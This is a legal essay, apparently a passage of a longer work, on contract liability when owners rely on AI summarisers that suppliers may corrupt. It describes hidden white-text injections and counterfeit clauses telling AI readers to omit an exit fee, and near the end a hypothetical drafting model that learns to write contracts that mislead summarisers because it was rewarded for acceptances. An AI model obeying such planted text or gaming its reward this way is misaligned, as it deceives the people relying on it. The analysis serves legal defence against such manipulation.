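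US patent law has both kinds of rule. According to Bush and Gray, the patent office can strike a document or end an application if the applicant breaches the certification that comes with every paper. Making an existing patent unenforceable is much harder, because a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office and that the deception changed the outcome. Letting an owner out of a three-year contract is closer to making a patent unenforceable, because the supplier would lose rights it already has.

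Hidden text is also easier to prove in a court filing than in a contract. Koebler could download Elliott's filings from the court's website and find the hidden text, and a filing names the person responsible for it. There is no public copy of the supplier's contract, and several people may have edited it before it reached the owner.

Even with proof, penalties like these would help the owner little. The Parauapebas fine went to the government, and Elliott's penalty changed only how he delivers his papers. The Brazilian courts also kept the misconduct separate from the merits, so the workers still received what the judges thought the law gave them. A court that treated the supplier the same way could condemn the hidden text and still enforce the exit fee. The supplier would argue that the fee was on the page for the owner to read.

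## The duty to read when a machine does the reading

That argument relies on the duty to read, the rule that a signature normally binds people to terms they could have read, whether or not they did. "Duty" is misleading, because the supplier could not sue the owner for failing to read. Knapp (2015), in *Is There a "Duty to Read"?*, explains that the rule takes effect later, when a court treats the signer as having read and understood the document.

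### Why courts hold people to terms they have not read

Courts often say explicitly that they want certainty. In a 1989 case that Knapp quotes, a Mississippi court said that any other approach "would absolutely destroy the value of all contracts." The rule also protects reliance, since the supplier may start work as soon as it has the owner's signature and cannot know what the owner read. *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* (Blasie, 2024) adds that the rule removes the temptation to lie afterwards about what was read. The rule also gives people an incentive to read, since they bear the loss from any term they miss.

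The incentive is the weakest of these reasons. Knapp argues that nobody reads, or could read, everything they sign, and that companies using standard forms don't want people to. Blasie gives the example of AT&T, which tested the envelope, the cover letter and the contract to make sure customers would not read the arbitration clause it was adding to their contract.

Reliance is a better reason, but only for a drafter who acts in good faith. A supplier can fairly take the owner's signature as agreement to the exit fee if it drafted the contract honestly, but not if it planted hidden text to make the owner think there was no fee.

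Some courts say they "conclusively" presume that signers know the terms. Knapp thinks this misdescribes what courts do, because they often accept that someone did not read a contract and still give that person relief. He would replace the duty with a "presumption of knowing assent", which the signer can rebut. The owner would still start at a disadvantage, but a judge would have to consider the saved summary as evidence of what the owner believed. Knapp admits that his presumption would have little effect of its own, because it leaves every other defence intact.

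### Where the rule stops

The duty to read applies only if people know, or have reason to know, that there are terms to read. Murray (2018), in *Drafting Blunder*, gives as examples a dry-cleaning ticket with a liability limit on the back and a smartphone brochure containing an arbitration clause. Courts often refuse to enforce such terms unless something alerted the customer to them.

The leading online case is *Specht v. Netscape*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2002. Visitors to Netscape's website clicked a button to download a free program. The licence terms included an arbitration clause, but visitors had to scroll past the button to see the link to them. The court held that the users had not agreed to arbitrate, because a reasonably careful person would not have known that the terms were there. The owner of the small firm could use *Specht* if the supplier had mentioned Schedule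 3 but left it out of the file. But if the schedule was attached to a document that was obviously a contract, the owner had enough notice.

A second limit concerns terms that nobody would expect. Under section 211(3) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a term in a standard form is not part of the agreement if the drafter had reason to believe that the other party would not have signed had they known about it. Under the official commentary, a court can infer this from a term that is bizarre or oppressive, or that defeats the main purpose of the deal. The inference is stronger if the term was hidden from view.

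Whether a $48,000 exit fee is that surprising depends on the rest of the deal. If the firm pays the supplier $50,000 a year, the fee is less than a year's payments and looks fairly ordinary. If the three-year term costs $30,000 in total, leaving costs more than staying, and a court could infer that the supplier knew no informed customer would agree to it. The owner cannot count on this argument, though, because courts have used the related doctrine of reasonable expectations mainly for insurance, and Knapp thinks that cases applying it to other standard forms are rare.

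Under section 157, a party's failure to discover the facts before signing does not rule out relief for mistake, unless it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and by reasonable standards of fair dealing. For someone who did not read the document, this rule mostly matters when the document misstates an earlier agreement. If the owner and the supplier had agreed by email that leaving would be free, the owner could ask a court to correct the contract despite not having read it. If they never discussed the subject, there is no earlier agreement to restore. Fraud can also defeat the duty to read, but in version A the supplier has not deceived anyone.

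### When the summariser simply errs

In version A, the contract states the fee plainly and the summariser gets it wrong. The owner will almost certainly have to pay. The mistake is the owner's alone, and Knapp expects claims based on such a mistake to fail when the drafter has done nothing wrong.

Courts already deal with people who depend on someone else to read for them. In *Arce v. U-Pull-It Auto Parts* (2008), which Blasie cites, a man who could not read a release argued that it did not bind him. The court replied that he could have asked someone who read both English and Spanish to translate it, or asked whether the junkyard had a Spanish-speaking employee. An article from IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, similarly says that insurance buyers must read their policies or at least have a lawyer or insurance professional read and explain them. Getting help is therefore an accepted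 way to learn what a contract says.

But the helper's mistake does not usually undo the contract. Knapp describes the *Stokes* case, in which a man lost a $250,000 deposit on a New York apartment. He could afford the apartment only by subletting it for commercial use, which was legally impossible, and he said everyone involved had known this, including his own lawyer. The court dismissed his claims against the seller's side, even though he alleged fraud, because he could have discovered the restriction himself. It allowed his claim against the lawyer to proceed.

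Another federal court held in *Meyers v. Sudfeld* that a client is not negligent merely for signing unread documents on her lawyer's advice. A North Carolina court seems to have taken the opposite view in *Marion Partners*, a result that Knapp calls indefensible. Apart from that case, the signer is still bound by the contract but can seek compensation from the adviser. The owner who used a summariser instead of a lawyer may have nobody comparable to sue.

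There is still a good case for leaving the version A loss with the owner rather than the supplier. The owner chose the summariser and could have checked its answer against Schedule 3. The supplier wrote an accurate contract and may not have known that the owner was using AI. If a summariser's error released customers from their contracts, a supplier's rights would depend on software it did not control. A customer who regretted a deal could also run a summariser repeatedly until it produced a helpful mistake, then claim to have relied on that summary.

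The owner can reply that using the summariser was an attempt to learn the terms, which is what the law requires. Knapp's comparison with the duty to mitigate supports this. After a breach, the injured party must take reasonable steps to limit the loss. If those steps fail, the law does not penalise that party, and it adds the reasonable cost of the steps to the damages. Knapp suggests that the duty to read could work similarly, so that a reasonable effort would count even if it failed.

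This is a good reason not to call the owner careless, but it does little to justify making an honest supplier bear the loss. In a mitigation case, the loss can fall on a party who has already broken the contract, whereas the supplier in version A has not broken it. The supplier also cannot see how hard the owner tried, and under contract law, agreement depends on what each side could reasonably infer from the other's words and conduct. The owner's effort should matter more if the supplier caused the error, because the supplier would then be blaming the owner for trusting a summary the supplier had corrupted.

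### Which text binds when the page and the file differ

The same objective standard suggests that the visible text should govern when a contract shows one text to people and gives software another. People read a contract by looking at it, so a reasonable supplier would take the owner's signature as agreement to the visible words. In Tritium's example, the page named Maryland law but the file stored "Delaware", so Maryland law should govern. By the same reasoning, a fee that appears as $48,000 remains $48,000 even if the file stores $480.

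The electronic format does not change this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines a record to include stored information that can be retrieved "in perceivable form". White text on a white page may meet that definition, since anyone can read it by selecting it and changing its colour. But hidden text can be part of an electronic record without anybody having agreed to it.

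A supplier that hid an extra charge in white text should not be able to collect it. The case against enforcement is stronger than in *Specht*, where users could have found the terms by scrolling and clicking.

Whether the owner can enforce hidden text against the supplier is a harder question. In one form of version B, the file has a counterfeit clause that grants free exit. The supplier wrote and sent the clause, so it can hardly complain that it had no notice. The owner could also cite section 201(2) of the *Restatement*. If the parties understand a term differently, and only one of them knows what the other thinks, the unaware party's understanding prevails. A supplier that planted the clause to make the owner believe in free exit knew, or at least expected, that it would.

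The obstacle is the visible fee. Section 201 helps a court interpret the parties' words, and "$48,000" is hard to interpret as zero. A court might prefer to treat the counterfeit clause as evidence of deception rather than as a term of the contract. This choice affects the owner's remedy. If the clause is a term, the owner can leave for free and the rest of the contract stands, but if it is evidence of deception, the owner still has to prove the other elements of a claim.

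The rule that the visible page prevails also needs exceptions. A blind customer may know a contract only through a screen reader, which speaks the stored text. If the software reads out $480, that customer had no reasonable opportunity to learn of a $48,000 fee, and the supplier should not be able to enforce the fee merely because sighted people could see it. And if two companies let their software make a deal with no person involved, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows, the systems process only the stored text, so there is a stronger case for treating that text as the agreement than the visible page.

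### Whether reading would have helped

The duty to read assumes that a person who reads a contract can learn what it says. Schwarcz and colleagues tested this by asking 2,440 Americans who had helped to choose a homeowners insurance policy whether a typical policy would cover each of seven losses. A control group of 974 answered from general knowledge. The other 1,466 also saw the relevant wording from the most common US policy form. The four excerpts totalled only 756 words, so nobody had to search a long document.

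| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Correct without the wording | Correct with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the house | No | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Customer of a home business slips on the path | No | 47.9% | 63.6% |
| Guest at a small party slips on the path | Yes | 52.3% | 65.7% |
| Deck collapses from termites nobody knew about | No | 39.0% | 20.2% |
| Deck collapses after the owner ignored termite warnings | No | 58.8% | 59.8% |
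| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62.0% | 37.1% |
| Switch that had been sparking causes a fire | Yes | 53.0% | 20.7% |

The policy wording improved people's answers about three of the seven losses, worsened them for three and made no real difference for one. It also made people more confident about six of them. For the deck with unknown termites, the share who felt confident rose from 31.6% to 56.9%, while the share who were right fell by almost half.

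Schwarcz and colleagues think many people stopped reading, or paid less attention, once they reached an apparent answer. The earthquake clause excludes damage from earth movement and only later restores cover for fire. For the faulty switch, the policy excludes losses from "neglect", but defines the word as failing to protect property during or after a loss. People who gave "neglect" its everyday meaning got the answer wrong. A reader of the supplier's contract in version D could make the same mistake with "Charges", which sounds as though it includes the exit fee but does not.

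The two insurance law experts on the team made a similar error. They first thought the policy covered the deck with unknown termites, and changed their minds only after several AI models pointed to a later clause. This supports the explanation that people read only part of the policy. It also casts some doubt on the study's claim that the wording was unambiguous, since two specialists first reached the opposite answer. The deck result is therefore weaker evidence that consumers cannot understand clear language. The results for the earthquake fire and the faulty switch do not have this problem.

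The study tested only insurance policies, which often give cover, take some of it away and then restore part of it. Schwarcz and colleagues do not know whether other consumer contracts are as confusing. An owner who read Schedule 3 in version A, which simply states a $48,000 fee for leaving, would probably have understood it, but reading the contract in version D might not have helped.

Courts tend to give businesses less protection than consumers, partly because they expect businesses to understand contracts better. In the study, people with a degree who said they had read and understood their own policies were no more accurate than others once they saw the wording. But only 170 people fit this description, and 97 of them saw the wording, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

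The findings already matter outside consumer law. Insurance Journal's *Are All Insurance Policies Ambiguous?* (2025) says that lawyers defending errors-and-omissions claims, which allege professional mistakes, regularly cite the customer's duty to read. The article argues that the findings call that defence into question.

### A duty to make contracts understandable

Benoliel and Becher (2019) object in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* that the duty to read is one-sided. Courts impose it on consumers, but suppliers generally have no duty to offer readable contracts.

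Schwarcz and colleagues argue that a term people cannot understand is equivalent to one they cannot find. Agreement to unread terms makes sense only if the signer had a real chance to learn them, which is why courts refuse to enforce terms hidden on a website. They propose that courts also refuse to enforce consumer terms when a survey shows that typical consumers cannot understand them. The consumer would have to provide the survey, and a company could protect itself by testing its wording in advance.

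This has some precedent. In *Gaunt v. John Hancock* (1947), a federal appeals court refused to read a life insurer's application form in a technical sense that ordinary applicants would not have understood. But courts in several states, including Texas, Utah and Washington, have rejected the doctrine of reasonable expectations, which supports such decisions. Schwarcz and colleagues also concede that litigants could design surveys to get the answers they want, and that surveys would make it harder to end weak cases early.

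Blasie wants a statute instead. He counts more than 500 state and federal plain-language laws and considers most of them ineffective. His model law would require sellers to make standard consumer contracts understandable to the average intended consumer. It would apply even if every term were fair, because he thinks being unable to understand a contract is a harm in itself and a reason to doubt that the parties made an agreement at all.

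Neither proposal would directly help the small firm, because it is not a consumer. For a consumer in the same position, both would be most useful in version D, where the contract gives "Charges" a meaning that few people would guess. They would help less against hidden text, which can accompany clear wording. In version A, clearer drafting might prevent some summariser errors, but a clear contract would satisfy the duty even if the summary was wrong.

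Under the *Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, which the American Law Institute published in 2024, by contrast, standard terms become part of the contract if consumers have reasonable notice of them and an opportunity to review them before agreeing, whether or not they read them. According to a 2022 draft that Blasie quotes, stricter rules on disclosure and assent are unlikely "to produce substantial benefit for consumers" because so few people read long forms. Consumers' main protection is that courts can strike down unfair terms afterwards.

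Consumer advocates criticised earlier drafts for making assent too easy. Berman (2020) defended the project, arguing that real assent had already faded from consumer deals because people rarely read or understand complex terms. On this view, courts should judge the terms themselves and stop pretending that consumers chose them. The case for this protection therefore rests partly on the assumption that consumers can't realistically read the terms, which AI summarisers call into question.

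### Do AI readers remove the excuse?

If a summariser can explain a contract in seconds for a few cents, a court may wonder why anyone should still be excused for not knowing the terms. Arbel and Becher considered this possibility in 2022 in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, they noted that the law often justifies helping consumers on the ground that contracts are hard to read. AI tools might make that justification obsolete, although other reasons for protecting consumers would remain.

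But Arbel and Becher also warned that judges might "relax their guard prematurely", partly because summarisers can make errors. The machine-generated summary on the website of Arbel (2022) distinguishes isolated errors from correlated ones and says both should be compared with human error rates. Correlated errors are worse for consumers as a group, because one popular summariser could misread the same standard form for thousands of customers.

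Repeated summary errors, unlike an isolated one, can also alert the supplier. If many customers complain that their summaries described exit as free, the supplier learns that people are signing under a false belief. A later customer would then have a better argument under section 211(3) that the supplier had reason to expect that anyone who knew about the fee would refuse to sign.

The other main reason was manipulation, which the legal system is "ill-equipped to detect or deter", according to their shorter essay. If courts expanded the duty to read because summarisers exist, a supplier could corrupt the owner's summary and then argue that the owner should have known about the fee because they had a summariser.

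They also worried about people who do not use these tools. Companies might offer better terms to customers they expect to compare contracts with AI, and worse terms to everyone else. A stricter duty to read would then do the most harm to the people with the worst terms.

Arbel and Becher were writing about GPT-3 in 2022, and newer models strengthen the case for a stricter duty to read. Models caught a clause that the experts on Schwarcz's team had misread, and the team wants regulators to encourage the use of AI readers. Better accuracy reduces the concern about accidental errors more than the concern about manipulation.

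Some courts already require very little to find that a party had an opportunity to read a contract. In *Heiges v. JP Morgan Chase Bank* (2007), which Knapp criticises, an employee said he had never seen the credit card agreement that made him personally liable for his employer's debt. The court answered that his monthly statements gave telephone numbers he could have called to get a copy. A court that accepts a telephone number as an opportunity to read could easily accept a free chatbot as one too.

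The argument for a stricter duty can also work against drafters, because it assumes that using a summariser is a reasonable way to learn what a contract says. If so, a customer who used a good one has behaved reasonably, even when the summary is wrong. A court cannot consistently blame one customer for not using a summariser and another for trusting one. It could require customers to use the tool and check every answer against the contract, but then they would have to read the contract anyway, and the tool would no longer save them effort.

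A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If the owner's summary correctly stated the $48,000 fee and the owner signed anyway, the owner knew about the fee and cannot claim surprise. The supplier could then use the saved summary as evidence. This version holds the owner to what was in the summary, without assuming that everyone who could use a summariser knows what it would have produced.

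## Misrepresentation and mistake when the drafter caused the misreading

The duty to read protects a supplier much less if the supplier caused the owner's misunderstanding. In the closest precedent, one side secretly retyped a document.

### A release retyped to look the same

In 1982 the retailer Dayton-Hudson dismissed John Hand, a lawyer who had worked there since 1967. It offered him $38,000 to give up all his claims and drafted a release on those terms. Hand believed his employment contract already entitled him to the money. He retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, kept the headings, paragraphs and punctuation, and added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. He attached the outline of his benefits in the same way. A company official signed without noticing the change, and the next year Hand sued on the two claims he had excepted.

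In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), the Sixth Circuit applied Michigan law and held that Hand had committed fraud by not telling the company what he had changed in a release. He had admitted wanting to "turn the tables". Hand could not rely on the company's duty to read the release, because that duty does not apply when the party enforcing the contract caused the failure to read by "some stratagem, trick, or artifice". The court upheld an order rewriting the release to match the company's version, which barred both of his claims.

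Hand never said anything false aloud, and his added words were on the page for anyone to read. A supplier who argues that the $48,000 fee was visible in Schedule 3 is in much the same position. But Dayton-Hudson had two advantages that the small firm lacks. It had written the original release, so it had good reason to think it knew what it was signing, and the court could restore that original text.

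### Whether the supplier asserted anything false

To undo a contract for misrepresentation, the owner has to show that the supplier made a false assertion, that the assertion was fraudulent or material, that it led the owner to sign, and that the owner was justified in relying on it.

A counterfeit clause in version B is an assertion, because the supplier sent a file that falsely stated that the customer could leave for free. False assertions may also be the most common kind of hidden text. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. More than 90% of the injections were invented facts, such as fictitious jobs, and the rest were instructions. Contract drafters may behave differently from job applicants.

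A hidden command is harder to classify, because "do not mention Schedule 3" is neither true nor false. Under section 160 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an act intended to keep another person from learning a fact, or known to be likely to do so, counts as an assertion that the fact does not exist. A seller who paints over a crack has legally asserted that there is no crack. *Sec 284 Active Concealment*, part of an old treatise, gives the example of someone who sealed the mouth of a cavern on land for sale and called it a mud-hole. A command that keeps the exit fee out of the summary works the same way. Under the official commentary, an act can count even if the other party could still have found the fact, so it is no defence that the owner could have read Schedule 3.

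Under section 160, an act can conceal the fee even if the act itself is visible, just as a seller who stands a wardrobe in front of a damp wall hides the damp. So it would not be enough for the supplier in version C to argue that the clause addressed to AI systems was in plain view.

In version D, the supplier has only chosen its words. The owner's best argument is that a literally true statement can be a misrepresentation if it leaves out a qualification the listener needs. A promise that the customer may leave "without paying any Charges" suggests leaving costs nothing.

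*Holbeck v. Williamson*, a 1931 Michigan case that the Sixth Circuit relied on, supports this. A man selling land knew that there was a highway tax on it and that the buyer expected him to pay all the taxes. He promised to pay "the 1928 land tax", and later claimed that he had chosen those words to exclude the highway tax. The court held that he had deceived the buyer. However, that buyer did not know about the highway tax, whereas the supplier's contract includes both the definition of "Charges" and the $48,000. The owner would probably need evidence that the supplier knew how customers were reading the promise.

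Flattering descriptions are even weaker grounds for a claim. Calling a fee "balanced" is an opinion, and courts rarely let one business rely on another's opinion of its own terms. But saying that the customer's lawyer confirmed that no charge applied is a false statement of fact. The owner would have recognised it as false if they had read it, but may have seen only the summariser's conclusion that leaving was free.

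The supplier can argue in every version that the printed page was accurate, but this is a weak defence to a claim about what the document says. If a salesman tells a customer that leaving is free and then hands over a contract with an exit fee, the customer may have a claim even though the page is accurate. Section 166, which lets courts correct a contract after fraud about its "contents or effect", would have little purpose if an accurate page were always a defence. The defence is strongest in version D, where the supplier provided only the accurate page.

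### A falsehood that passes through a machine

The supplier may also argue that it told no person anything false, because the misleading text went to software and the software misinformed the owner.

Section 533 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers fraud that reaches its victim through someone else. A person who lies to a third person is liable in damages to another who justifiably relies on the lie, if the liar intended or had reason to expect that the third person would pass on its substance and that it would influence the other's conduct in the type of transaction involved. Nogacki applies this to contracts in his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec. He compares a summariser to an interpreter who turns legal language into plain speech, and calls it "a very obliging third person".

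The supplier's expectations are easy to infer in versions B and C, because text that addresses AI systems, or that only software can read, has no obvious purpose except to affect the output a user gets from a model. But a summariser is not a person, so a court would have to extend section 533 to software or treat the toolmaker as the third person, although nobody at the toolmaker may ever have seen the file.

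Section 533 also requires a falsehood that someone can pass on. A counterfeit clause or a command to report that exit is free meets this requirement, but a command to skip Schedule 3 does not. In that last case, the owner could rely on section 550 of the same *Restatement*, under which someone who intentionally keeps the other party from acquiring material information is liable as if they had stated that it did not exist.

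The owner may be able to argue that the summariser was an instrument for inspecting the contract, rather than a person, and that the supplier interfered with its reading. Similarly, a dealer who winds back a car's odometer commits fraud even if he never mentions the mileage and the buyer gets the false number from the odometer.

The comparison is imperfect because the dealer controls the odometer and knows that buyers look at it, whereas the owner chose the summariser and the supplier may not have known that the owner was using one. In versions B and C, the text is good evidence that the supplier at least expected the owner to use one. In version D, the owner would need other evidence, such as an email mentioning the summary or records of the supplier testing the clause on popular summarisers.

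### Intent, materiality and cause

The owner can undo the contract if the misrepresentation was either fraudulent or material. A misrepresentation is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, and a false statement that a customer can leave a three-year contract for free easily meets that test. An owner who only wants to undo the contract therefore need not prove that the supplier meant to deceive anyone, unless the claim depends on concealment under section 160. Concealment requires intent or knowledge.

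Proof of intent matters for damages and for having the contract corrected. Hidden text is good evidence of intent, and the judge in Elliott's case inferred it from concealment in a court filing. A visible instruction to report something false is nearly as good. A narrow definition of "Charges" is weaker evidence because it could come from a cautious lawyer or an old template. The standard of proof may also be high. The Sixth Circuit noted that Michigan requires clear and convincing evidence that one party knew the document did not reflect the other's intention. Hand's affidavit provided that evidence, but few suppliers will be as candid.

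The owner also has to connect the supplier's text to the false summary, and the summary to the signature. Summarisers leave out fees by themselves, so the supplier will say that this one would have erred anyway. An investigator can test this by comparing repeated runs with and without the suspect text. If the text never makes a summary more accurate, the share of false summaries that it caused is

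(error rate with the text − error rate without it) ÷ error rate with the text.

These hypothetical rates show how much depends on the summariser's normal performance:

| Fee missing without the text | Fee missing with the text | Share of false summaries caused by the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 86% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% |

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the owner would want to show that the text more than doubled the error rate. This is harder with an unreliable summariser. If it normally missed the fee 40% of the time, a text that raised that to 70% would have caused only about 43% of the false summaries.

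The link between the summary and the signature is easier to prove. Under section 167 of the contracts *Restatement*, the misrepresentation must have contributed substantially to the decision to sign, but need not be the only reason. An owner who asked the summariser how much it would cost to leave the contract, and saved the answer, has good evidence of that link, while one who asked only for a general summary and never thought about leaving has much less.

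### Whether the owner was justified in trusting the summary

The supplier's most serious argument is that no reasonable business would rely on a fallible model when making a three-year commitment. Toolmakers commonly warn users to check their products' answers.

Under section 172, carelessness in not discovering the facts makes reliance unjustified only if the careless party acted in bad faith or fell short of reasonable standards of fair dealing. An owner who used a well-known summariser and asked sensible questions seems to meet that standard, at least if nothing in the answer looked wrong. Section 157 sets the same standard for mistake, and a dispute between two investors shows how it can work.

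ASB, an adviser to pension funds, and Scion, a student-housing company, had agreed by email how to divide the profits from joint property projects. ASB's law firm then put one paragraph in the wrong place in the contract, which gave Scion a share of the profits before the investors had recovered their capital. One of Scion's founders noticed and kept quiet. A property that had cost about $48 million was later worth $35.5 million, but Scion claimed $1.83 million for a stake in which it had invested $479,000.

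ASB's president had not carefully read the agreement for that property and relied on his staff and lawyers to tell him about changes. In *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not prevent correction of the contracts, and accepted that a senior decision-maker need not read every word of every agreement. The owner could argue that relying on a summariser is similar, though a court may expect more from lawyers than from software and so find reliance on lawyers more reasonable.

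The Delaware Supreme Court, however, limited the ruling to correcting contracts and kept its older rule that a party cannot undo a contract it never read. An owner in Delaware who read only the summary might get the exit clause corrected but be unable to cancel the contract, unless fraud is an exception. Delaware judges can also be strict with businesses that ask no questions. McCarter & English's *Delaware Court of Chancery Refuses to Save Investor From Itself* describes an investor that lost in 2023 because it had not read the agreements or asked questions before closing.

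The supplier could also cite section 154 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, under which a party bears the risk of a mistake if it knew its knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. An owner who saw a warning that the summary might contain errors and signed without checking fits this description fairly well.

That rule governs claims of mistake, so an owner who can prove misrepresentation should rely on that instead. The owner also has a good answer to the rule itself, because the warning covers the model's ordinary errors but not a supplier's corruption of its answer. Similarly, a company that hires a translator accepts the risk that she may mistranslate a word, but not the risk that the other side will bribe her.

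Many contracts also include a clause in which the customer confirms that it relied on no statement outside the document. Delaware courts often enforce such clauses between businesses. But in *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006), a Delaware judge refused to let a seller use one to escape liability for deliberate lies in the contract itself. The owner would argue that the counterfeit clause was inside the file, while the supplier would point out that the owner relied on a summary outside it.

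### Undoing the contract or correcting it

The owner has four possible routes under the *Restatement*:

| Route | What the owner has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (section 164) | A fraudulent or material misrepresentation that led to the signature, and justified reliance | The owner may undo the contract |
| Reformation (section 166) | A fraudulent misrepresentation about the document's contents or effect that led to the signature, and justified reliance | The court may rewrite the contract to match what the supplier asserted |
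| One-sided mistake (section 153) | A mistake about a basic assumption that seriously worsened the deal, whose risk the owner did not bear, and which the supplier had reason to know of or caused through its own fault | The owner may undo the contract |
| Interpretation (section 201(2)) | The supplier knew what the owner took a term to mean, and the owner did not know that the supplier meant something else | The owner's meaning governs |

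Section 153 also allows relief if enforcement would be unconscionable. Some courts are more favourable to the owner than the table suggests. In a 2007 California appeal that the legal research company Alexi quotes, the court treated proof that the other party knew of or caused the mistake as one ground for relief. Proof that the mistaken party did not bear the risk was part of a separate ground.

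Undoing the contract removes all its terms, including the exit fee. Each side normally has to return what it received, so the owner may have to pay for services already used. The owner also has to act promptly, and may lose the right to undo the contract by continuing to use the service after discovering the deception.

Correction suits an owner who wants to keep the service but be free to leave. It worked for Dayton-Hudson because the company had its original release, and for ASB because the parties had agreed their terms by email. Page points out in *Sec 2218 Mistake On One Side Inequitable Conduct On The Other* that there may be no earlier agreement to restore when one side caused the other's mistake. Under section 166, the court can use the terms the supplier asserted. A counterfeit clause granting free exit gives the court the exact words, and a stored figure of $480 gives it an amount.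 The misleading definition in version D provides neither, so a judge would have to invent the term.

The judges in *Hand* did not fully agree on correction. Judge Wellford thought that the company could have set the release aside and recovered its $38,000, but doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to hold Hand to the company's version. He accepted the result partly because Hand had never offered to return the money.

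The owner also cannot treat the summary as the agreed terms. In *Parke Bancorp v. 659 Chestnut*, a borrower sued over a 5% charge for repaying a loan early, because the bank's loan officer had said during negotiations that there would be a penalty-free period. The borrower won at trial, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Everyone had known that the officer could not bind the bank and that any terms needed its loan committee's approval. A summariser has even less authority to speak for the supplier, so the owner has to rely on something the supplier put in the file.

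Section 201(2) suits version D best, because the dispute is about what "Charges" means. If the supplier knew that the owner understood "Charges" to include any payment for leaving, the owner's meaning prevails as long as the owner did not know about the special definition. If the supplier merely had reason to know how the owner understood the term, the owner's meaning prevails only if the owner had no reason to know of the special definition. The owner did have reason to know, because the definition was on page 2. Without proof that the supplier actually knew, the owner will probably lose on this ground.

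The supplier's knowledge can also change the result in version A, where the summariser erred on its own. Suppose the owner emails the supplier before signing to say how useful it is that the firm can leave for free. Under section 161, if a party knows that speaking up would correct the other's mistake about a document's contents, its silence counts as a denial. Scion lost for much the same reason, having stayed silent about an error by the other side's lawyers.

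### When the drafting model misleads without being told to

The supplier may not have planned the misreading. Suppose its staff ask a drafting model for a contract that customers will sign quickly. The developers trained the model on past deals and rewarded it for versions that customers accepted. Customers accepted more often when the AI summary left out the exit fee, so the model learned to write contracts that produced such summaries. Nobody at the supplier asked for misleading text or noticed it.

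The supplier is still responsible for the words, because it sent them as its own. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act explains that people who use a tool are generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws, likewise treats an automated system's actions as those of the person who uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

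Attributing knowledge to the supplier is harder when a model wrote the misleading clause. If an employee had written it, a court would usually treat what the employee knew as the supplier's knowledge. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program cannot be an agent, only an instrument of the person using it. So even if the model's logs included a plan to make summarisers miss the fee, the usual rule would not treat the supplier as knowing about that plan.

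The leading case on knowledge in automated deals comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that Maxime Boonen had designed. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that brought in outside prices. Orders became scarce, and the exchange automatically closed the positions of customers who had traded on credit, buying the currency ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left came from B2C2, whose program priced its ether at about 250 times the normal rate when it found hardly any other orders. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

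In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) ruled four to one that the mistake did not undo the trades. Both trading programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. It found that he had set the extreme price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

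The majority added two points that would help the owner. The programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the exact one. The relevant period also runs until the parties make the contract, so the law of mistake can apply to someone who learns of the problem later in that period and lets the program continue in order to profit from it. The judges were responding partly to criticism from the legal scholars Low and Mik, who warned that companies could otherwise escape the law of mistake just by automating their contracts.

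The test fits a language model badly. The supplier's model may produce different clauses from the same request, and its developers did not choose the wording of any. The developers may work for another company and know nothing about exit fees. What the supplier's own staff knew therefore seems more relevant, including what they learned after they started using the model. If the supplier kept sending the same contract after customers complained about false summaries, it would be hard to call the deception accidental.

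The Singapore court's requirement that only a mistaken party would accept the terms is also too demanding here, because some customers would knowingly accept a $48,000 exit fee in return for a low price. Wilful blindness is more promising, because the Singapore Court of Appeal treats a party that shuts its eyes to the obvious as having actual knowledge. A supplier might fall into this category if it saw acceptances jump after changing one clause and deliberately avoided finding out why.

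Lord Mance, who dissented, reasoned that any human would have found it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. On this approach, a court doesn't need to identify the right programmer and establish their state of mind. Applied to the supplier, the test would be what a reasonable person who had seen the file and knew the circumstances would have realised. A sentence in white text telling AI models to report free cancellation would be damning, while the definition of "Charges" might seem merely awkward.

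The majority's reasoning also supports leaving the owner with the loss in version A. The judges could not see how a falsehood B told A would undo A's contract with C, even if it led A to accept C's offer, when C neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it. A summariser that errs on a clean contract is in B's position, and the supplier is in C's.

In the United States, the owner may be able to undo the contract without settling whose knowledge counts. If the model inserted a counterfeit clause granting free exit, the supplier made a false and material statement, and section 164 does not require the supplier to have known this. Section 166 does require fraud before a contract can be corrected, so the owner could probably undo the contract but not have it corrected.

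Section 160 does not cover a command that nobody at the supplier noticed, because it requires intent or knowledge. To rely on this in version C, the supplier would have to say that it had not read its own contract, which is awkward for a party that wants to hold the owner to the duty to read. If the command was hidden, the owner's best argument is that, under section 153, the supplier was at fault for sending a machine-written file without checking it, and that this fault caused the mistake. A court might reject this argument if such checks are still unusual, but it should get stronger as more suppliers learn what drafting models can do.

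### Deceit and error in Polish law

Under article 84 of the Polish Civil Code, a party can undo a contract because of a material error about its content if the other side caused the error (even without fault), knew about it, or could easily have noticed it. This covers a supplier whose model added misleading text without anyone asking it to. The owner would have to show that the text caused the error, but not what anyone at the supplier knew.

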